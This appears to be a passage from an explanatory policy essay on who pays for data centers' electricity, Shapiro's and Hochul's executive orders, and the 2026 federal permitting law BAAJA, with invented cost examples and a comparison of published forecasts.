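State regulators approve the prices that most utilities charge, usually with separate rates for groups such as households and factories. When a utility builds a substation or a power line, its customers repay the cost over many years. In Pennsylvania, utilities have spread the cost of grid upgrades across all their customers, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order*.

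Marshall recommends that other states follow Virginia in creating a large-load rate class, a separate category for very large electricity users such as data centers, with its own prices and contract terms. Regulators can then charge those users for equipment that the utility builds for them.

In this invented example, a utility spends $100 million on a substation and lines for one data center. Ignoring interest, its customers repay $10 million a year for ten years. The data center uses 20% of the utility's electricity, and 800,000 other customers use the rest. The last column adds a contract requiring the data center's owner to pay the full $100 million even if it leaves early.

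| Invented example | No separate class | Separate class | Separate class plus guaranteed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center stays ten years | Data center pays $20 million, others $80 million | Data center pays $100 million | Data center pays $100 million |
| Data center closes after four years | Data center pays $8 million, others $92 million | Data center pays $40 million, others $60 million | Owner pays $100 million |

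Without a separate class, every other customer pays $100 over the decade for equipment they didn't need, or $115 if the data center closes early. If the owner goes bankrupt, even the guarantee is worth little unless the utility has collected a deposit or other security.

A rate class also doesn't stop data centers from raising the market price of power for everyone. The grid operator PJM, which serves Pennsylvania and nearby states, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. PJM's independent monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the cost of the last four auctions to data centers, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Protecting Pennsylvania Consumers from Data Center Impacts* (2026).

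The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a study finding that data centers slightly lowered average US electricity rates between 2015 and 2024, because their steady demand spread the grid's fixed costs over more sales. Both findings may be right, because the study measures a national average only through 2024, while the PJM figures cover recent auctions in a region where demand has grown faster than supply.

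A bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would promote the same principle of making data centers pay. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 52–0 in July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers' Growing Energy Demands* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centers that need at least 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the power plants, lines and other upgrades that serve them. Regulators could still reject the idea, which helps explain the unanimous vote.

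*Data center energy bill hits speed bump* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft supported the bill, while Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and Food and Water Watch urged lawmakers to vote against it. Pallone called it "not nearly enough". The House passed the bill in September, but it failed in the Senate. In the permitting law of December 2026, Congress returned to the question of who pays for power lines.

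### Veto points and the Memphis case

Communities need some bargaining power to get better deals, and The New Republic argues that the abundance agenda would take it away. Residents have used public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits to block or delay tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers. Abundance writers often criticize these same procedures as veto points.

The magazine's main example is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's xAI started running its Colossus data center without going through the permitting process. By The New Republic's account, the site released toxic pollution over a community that already had dirty air. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some City Council members knew nothing about the project. The article, a polemic, calls xAI's conduct only "potentially" illegal.

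The best reply is that the problems in Memphis came from a company skipping the permitting process, not from government speeding it up. A permit can be issued quickly and still contain strict pollution limits. Extra hearings would not have helped residents who didn't know the project existed. Memphis needed officials who would enforce the rules and tell the public what they had agreed to, and Klein and Thompson also want a more capable government.

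But this reply is incomplete, because a lawsuit by neighbors may be the only way to enforce the law if regulators ignore a violation. Abundance Democrats who want fewer lawsuits should say which ones they would restrict. They could allow suits to enforce a pollution limit but restrict suits claiming that an environmental study omitted something, which are the suits that critics of NEPA usually complain about.

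They could also treat each kind of project differently. The New Republic concedes that apartments, transmission lines and data centers face different rules, so a state can make apartments easier to build without loosening air permits for gas turbines. Opponents of the Maine power line used their legal rights to delay clean electricity for years, so the same rights can also harm causes the left supports.

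A harder test for abundance politicians may come from Washington. The New Republic reports that in August 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency moved to scrap a rule requiring states to announce air-permit applications for data centers and their power plants and to take public comments on them. Scrapping the rule would remove a veto point, but it would also make it harder for neighbors to discover another case like Memphis.

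The left doesn't agree on moratoriums either. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a pause on construction but criticizes the bill's emphasis on redistribution, job losses and climate justice, because local campaigns have succeeded by appealing to conservatives too. Kathy Castor, the Florida Democrat who cosponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, rejects a national ban: "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) reports that 23% of the Democrats elected to Congress in November had backed a ban or moratorium at some level of government.

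### Josh Shapiro changes course

Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, had to choose among these positions. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes him as an informal leader of the abundance movement. In 2025 he promoted $20 billion of Amazon investment, mostly for data centers, and said he was "ensuring the future of AI and innovation runs right through the Commonwealth". That June he boasted of helping to win local support for "more data centers".

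In February 2026, Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro announced conditions for data center developers, and in May he offered faster permits and tax breaks to those that met them. The state House voted 134–68 in June to write the conditions into law, but the Republican Senate did not act. On August 18, Shapiro signed an executive order covering new permit applications for data centers that need more than 25 megawatts.

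Under the order, a developer can sign a binding agreement to pay for all the electricity infrastructure its project needs, consult residents early, hire local workers and conserve water. The state environmental agency then reviews its permit applications as they come in, but issues no permits until the project has its local approvals. A developer that refuses to sign can still apply, but the agency won't start reviewing its applications until the project has local approvals and any water permits, and won't issue any permit until it has reviewed all the applications. The governor's press release, *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), says less precisely that the agency will review applications only from developers that commit.

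The order also removes data centers from the state's fast-track permit program, denies a sales tax exemption to developers that don't meet the conditions, and bars state agencies from using nondisclosure agreements. Shapiro's energy counsel will ask utility regulators to have data centers lose power first in an emergency.

Aton and Marshall (2026) write in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* that the order will effectively halt projects that local officials oppose. Before the state issues a permit, developers must now get the approvals that zoning and subdivision ordinances already require. A local refusal therefore stops a project earlier, which an abundance writer would call a stronger veto point.

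R Street Institute's *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* calls the order an "about-face" and accuses Shapiro of following the polls. About a month earlier, he had boasted of making Pennsylvania "a national model for speed" in permitting. R Street thinks he is giving up a lot of money, since data centers supply nearly half of property tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, objected to changing the rules midway through existing investments.

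Shapiro did reverse himself on speed, and opposition to data centers had risen in polls. In a July Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community. Shapiro says conversations with residents changed his mind. But he announced his conditions in February, before most of the rise in opposition, and they resemble the deals Marshall recommends. He also still wants some kinds of projects built faster. R Street leaves out a section of the order that directs the environmental agency to find ways to speed up permits for clean power plants and energy storage on previously developed land.

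Some critics wanted him to go further, including his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, who called for a statewide moratorium. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the order "a strong start".

Pennsylvania's Democratic senator, John Fetterman, stayed closer to Shapiro's 2025 position. He opposes moratoriums, which he called "China First", because he thinks they would help China overtake the United States. As a senator, he does not issue state permits, so he did not have to decide what to require of a particular developer.

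Hochul went further than Shapiro. Her executive order stops New York from issuing permits for the largest data centers for one year, even if a developer accepts conditions or a town wants the project. She cited utility bills and strain on natural resources. Ocasio-Cortez praised the order, and Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026) suggests the gap between centrists and progressives on moratoriums may be narrowing. Half of the Democrats elected governor in November had backed a ban or moratorium, according to Data Center Watch's preliminary count.

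## The federal permitting law of December 2026

Governors can attach conditions to data centers, but Congress writes the rules for many of the power lines and gas pipelines that supply them. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up federal approval of energy projects and makes data centers pay more for the grid. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress, which supports the bill, calls it the most ambitious effort to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history.

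### How it passed

Congress rarely makes major changes to permitting law. The last was in 2005, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research firm Rhodium Group. Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia tried to pass another in 2022 but lost a Senate vote. His 2024 bill cleared its committee 15–4 but never reached the floor.

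In December 2025, the House passed the SPEED Act by 221–196, with only 11 Democrats in favor. It narrowed the effects that agencies must study under NEPA and cut the time to sue over a study from six years to 150 days. Most Democrats objected that it weakened environmental review and did nothing to get power lines built. A late change also left the Trump administration free to keep obstructing offshore wind farms.

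The senators who wrote BAAJA added a section on power lines and another on who pays for data centers' electricity. They were the top Republican and Democrat on each of two committees: Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island on one, and Mike Lee of Utah and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico on the other. In September 2026 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3, according to Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). Heinrich blocked it in the Senate because he thought it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill* (2026). On September 30, he and the other three senators introduced BAAJA.

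The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, counts 15 Democrats in favor, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota were the only Republicans to vote against it. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1. House Republicans voted 203–11 for the bill and House Democrats voted 165–46 against it, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026).

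Most Democrats in Congress therefore opposed the law, but it could not have passed without those who supported it. If the 46 House Democrats who voted yes had voted no, the bill would have lost 203–222. Without its Democratic supporters in the Senate, it would have had 47 votes there, short of the 60 that most bills need.

### What the law changes

BAAJA runs to more than 400 pages, and senators amended it between September and November. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) summarizes the September version, which stated that a NEPA study is an informational document and that the process never dictates a decision. Courts already read NEPA that way. In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies' studies, but later judges can undo a precedent more easily than a statute.

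The more practical NEPA changes affect whether an agency must do a study at all. A "categorical exclusion" is a type of action that an agency or Congress has decided normally has no significant environmental effect. The September bill let agencies combine two or more exclusions for one project. It also let them skip a study if a state, a tribe or another federal agency had already done an equivalent review. R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) approves of new exclusions for rewiring power lines and upgrading gas pipelines.

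Congress put time limits on NEPA studies in 2023. BAAJA adds others, including a timeline for endangered species consultations. The Institute for Progress calls the law's deadlines "firm". The September text also gave agencies 180 days to rewrite their NEPA procedures. If that period survived the amendments, the new procedures are due around the start of June 2027.

BAAJA also sets new limits on court review under NEPA, the Clean Water Act and the historic preservation law, according to the Institute for Progress. The NEPA limits cover the kind of suit that abundance writers have long criticized. The Clean Water Act limits are harder to defend because they apply to disputes over permits to fill streams and wetlands. Oil & Gas Watch, a news site critical of the industry, says the law could also restrict agencies' power to enforce pollution rules.

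Supporters note that BAAJA writes public comment into NEPA. *Legal Scholars Raise New Alarms About BAAJA* (Camacho, 2026) lists the bill's treatment of community input among its harms. Both views could be correct, since the bill may give residents a firmer right to comment but less chance of winning in court when an agency ignores them.

Permits will also be harder for a later administration to revoke. Both parties had grievances, since Joe Biden canceled the Keystone XL oil pipeline's permit in 2021 and Trump's officials halted offshore wind farms during construction in 2025. According to Oil & Gas Watch, companies can in some cases sue the government for billions of dollars if it denies a permit or interferes with a project. The protection covers gas as well as wind. Lavelle (2026) reports in the Inside Climate News article *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight*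 that opponents fear the protection will lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land.

The section on power lines has the widest support. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, reports that even environmental groups fighting BAAJA call its grid reforms vital to the country's climate goals. Developers of interstate power lines have usually needed approval from every state on the route, while developers of interstate gas pipelines apply to one agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). BAAJA gives FERC a larger role in permitting interstate power lines and changes how regions plan them and divide their cost. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), a November draft, would also ban the "right of first refusal", which lets an existing utility claim a new line in its territory before competitors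 may bid.

### Who pays for the grid

A state can create a large-load rate class for the electricity that data centers buy from local utilities, but FERC oversees most charges for using long-distance lines. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law makes utilities charge data centers more for using those lines and put the extra money toward lowering other customers' charges. The law also offers states a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of further protections that they may adopt, so how well it shields households will depend partly on state regulators.

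Utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centers, according to a fact sheet from Heinrich that Edwards cites. That would help address Yglesias's complaint that nobody has good figures on the industry. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) describes a program that offers local governments technical advice about data centers. Towns could use the advice when they negotiate with developers, but the program gives them no new power to refuse projects.

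The payment rule may soon have a large exception. On the day Trump signed BAAJA, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, by unanimous consent. The bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or related services, according to *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026). Earthjustice, an environmental law group, thinks the wording could cover cloud companies and even services such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it calls the effect uncertain. On its broadest reading, the bill would exempt many of the companies that the rule was written for. Johnson, who opposes BAAJA, expected a House vote around December 8.

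### A power line and a gas plant under the old and new rules

In this invented example, a developer wants to build a 300-mile transmission line across three states and some federal land. It would carry wind power to a region where a large data center is about to open.

| Stage | Before BAAJA | Under BAAJA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the level of study | Federal agencies might disagree | The lead agency's choice binds the others |
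| Environmental study | About 34 months for a typical line that needs a full study | More deadlines, and sometimes an equivalent state or tribal review instead |
| Approving the route | Any of the three states could refuse | FERC has more power to issue a permit |
| Lawsuits | Opponents often had up to six years to sue over the study | Tighter limits on court review |
| Change of president | New officials could try to revoke the permit | Revoking it is harder, and the developer may be able to claim damages |
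| Paying for the line | Customers across the region share the cost | The data center pays more and other customers less |

King and colleagues report the 34-month median from 53 full studies of power lines since 2010. The median for 35 pipelines was 15 months. If the new rules cut both by a third, a power line would save about 11 months and a pipeline 5. This difference is the best argument that a neutral speedup helps clean energy more, because wind and solar farms depend on long new power lines, which have had the slowest approvals.

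If the data center's owner instead builds a gas plant next door, BAAJA's changes to NEPA would do little for the plant itself, since a plant on private land usually needs a state air permit but no NEPA study. The changes would do more for an interstate pipeline that supplies the plant. The developer might also benefit from easier Clean Water Act permits and from the protection against revocation. A data center with its own plant needs less power from the grid, so its owner might avoid some of the new charges. Edwards reports that Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International, an environmental group, told Time that the bill "creates a backdoor for fossil fuels to enter the grid through data centers".

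### Why Democrats split

According to DiGangi's *Permitting reform bill heads to House as Democratic divisions persist* (2026), some Democrats thought the party should not accept the bill's changes to environmental law and to state and tribal authority, while others thought they could get nothing better from a Republican president.

The Sierra Club wanted Democrats to wait until January, when they would control both houses and could write a clean energy bill without concessions to gas. But Trump, who will be president until January 2029, could veto that bill. Blum reports that any version was considered less likely to pass under Democratic control. Waiting would have given Democrats more say over the text, but probably no law for two years. The Sierra Club has a stronger case on implementation, because Trump's appointees will run the agencies for those two years and will be the first to use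 the new rules.

Tribes across the country oppose the bill's changes to the National Historic Preservation Act, an objection that has little to do with gas or AI. The National Congress of American Indians said late amendments left the most damaging provisions intact. A forecast of lower emissions does not address the concern that a tribe may lose its say over a burial ground. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, said she supports permitting reform and has championed proposals to make clean energy easier to build, but she voted no because of the changes to the preservation act. Her vote shows that a Democrat could share much of the abundance agenda and still reject this law.

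Labor was also divided over the law. Blum reports that union groups praised it, while Oil & Gas Watch lists labor groups that opposed it because they feared AI would eliminate jobs. The NAACP also opposed it. Oil and gas companies, large technology companies and data center developers supported it.

Politico reported in December that abundance groups were claiming the law as their victory. The Institute for Progress had promoted it, and the votes of the 46 House Democrats were decisive, but Republicans, who voted for it almost unanimously, deserve at least as much credit. Regunberg attacked the movement again that month in an essay called "The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors".

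The list of backers partly supports the Revolving Door Project's charge that energy companies back the movement for the sake of gas pipelines. When BAAJA passed, the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, called it "a historic turning point". But the head of the American Clean Power Association, which represents wind and solar companies, also welcomed it. Evergreen Action, a climate group, titled a November post *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill, Not a Pro Data Center Bill*.

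### What forecasters expect

The provisions are now law, but their effects on bills and pollution are still predictions, and the people making them measured different things.

King and colleagues modeled the country with and without the September version of the bill. They included only its rules for power lines and gas pipelines and its charges on data centers. Goggin and colleagues, at the consultancy Grid Strategies, estimated only what data centers would pay for transmission. *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (Cha and Kircher 2026), a memo from two university researchers to congressional staff, assessed the data center provisions. Oil & Gas Watch counted gas plants that developers had already planned.

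| Who | Prediction | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Household electric bills $50–78 a year lower in 2040; 17–249 gigawatts more clean power by then; emissions 5–148 million metric tons lower in 2040 | The September bill's main rules on lines, pipelines and data center charges, compared with no bill |
| Goggin and colleagues | Data centers pay $55 billion for transmission over about ten years, $35 billion more than under current policy | Transmission charges only |
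| Cha and Kircher | Faster data center construction, with little or no benefit for affordability | Data center provisions |
| Oil & Gas Watch | At least 95 gas plants planned for data centers could together emit more greenhouse gas than Australia | All the planned plants, whether or not the law affects them |

The Rhodium forecast and the Australia comparison can both be right. AI could greatly increase emissions from gas plants while BAAJA keeps the total slightly lower than it would be without the law. To show that the law raises emissions, opponents would need to estimate how many of the 95 plants would be built only because of it.

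Rhodium's ranges are very wide, though. The high figure for clean power is almost 15 times the low one. The projected cut in emissions is at most 2 or 3% of current US emissions, and could be close to nothing. King and colleagues also expect the law to raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8–15%, on top of a large increase already under way. Their emissions figure is for the American economy, so it presumably leaves out emissions from burning the exported gas abroad.

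The savings on bills are modest in every estimate. Rhodium estimates $4 to $6.50 a month, and not until 2040. The extra $35 billion in Goggin and colleagues' estimate would be about $26 a year per household, even if households received all of it. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Meta board member John Arnold, helped fund that estimate. Both forecasts came out before the Senate passed the exemption in S. 5848, which could reduce the savings further.

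### Whether AI brought permitting reform for clean energy

Klein and Thompson hoped that AI's demand for power would lead to permitting reform for clean energy. Much of that has happened. Manchin's bills failed in 2022 and 2024, and BAAJA passed once data centers had made electricity an urgent problem for both parties. Other causes may have mattered as much, including Trump's support and Democrats' wish to protect wind projects from him. Public anger at data centers also shaped the deal by giving Heinrich a reason to insist that the centers pay. Klein and Thompson did not anticipate that in their book.

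Gas developers also get most of the advantages that the faster process gives clean energy, and they have a friendlier administration until 2029. Wind, solar and battery projects may still gain more in the end. They made up 85% of the more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025, though developers will never build some of them. Rhodium expects BAAJA to nearly triple the recent pace of building transmission lines between regions. If those lines are still unbuilt in the 2030s, data center companies will probably have bought gas plants instead.
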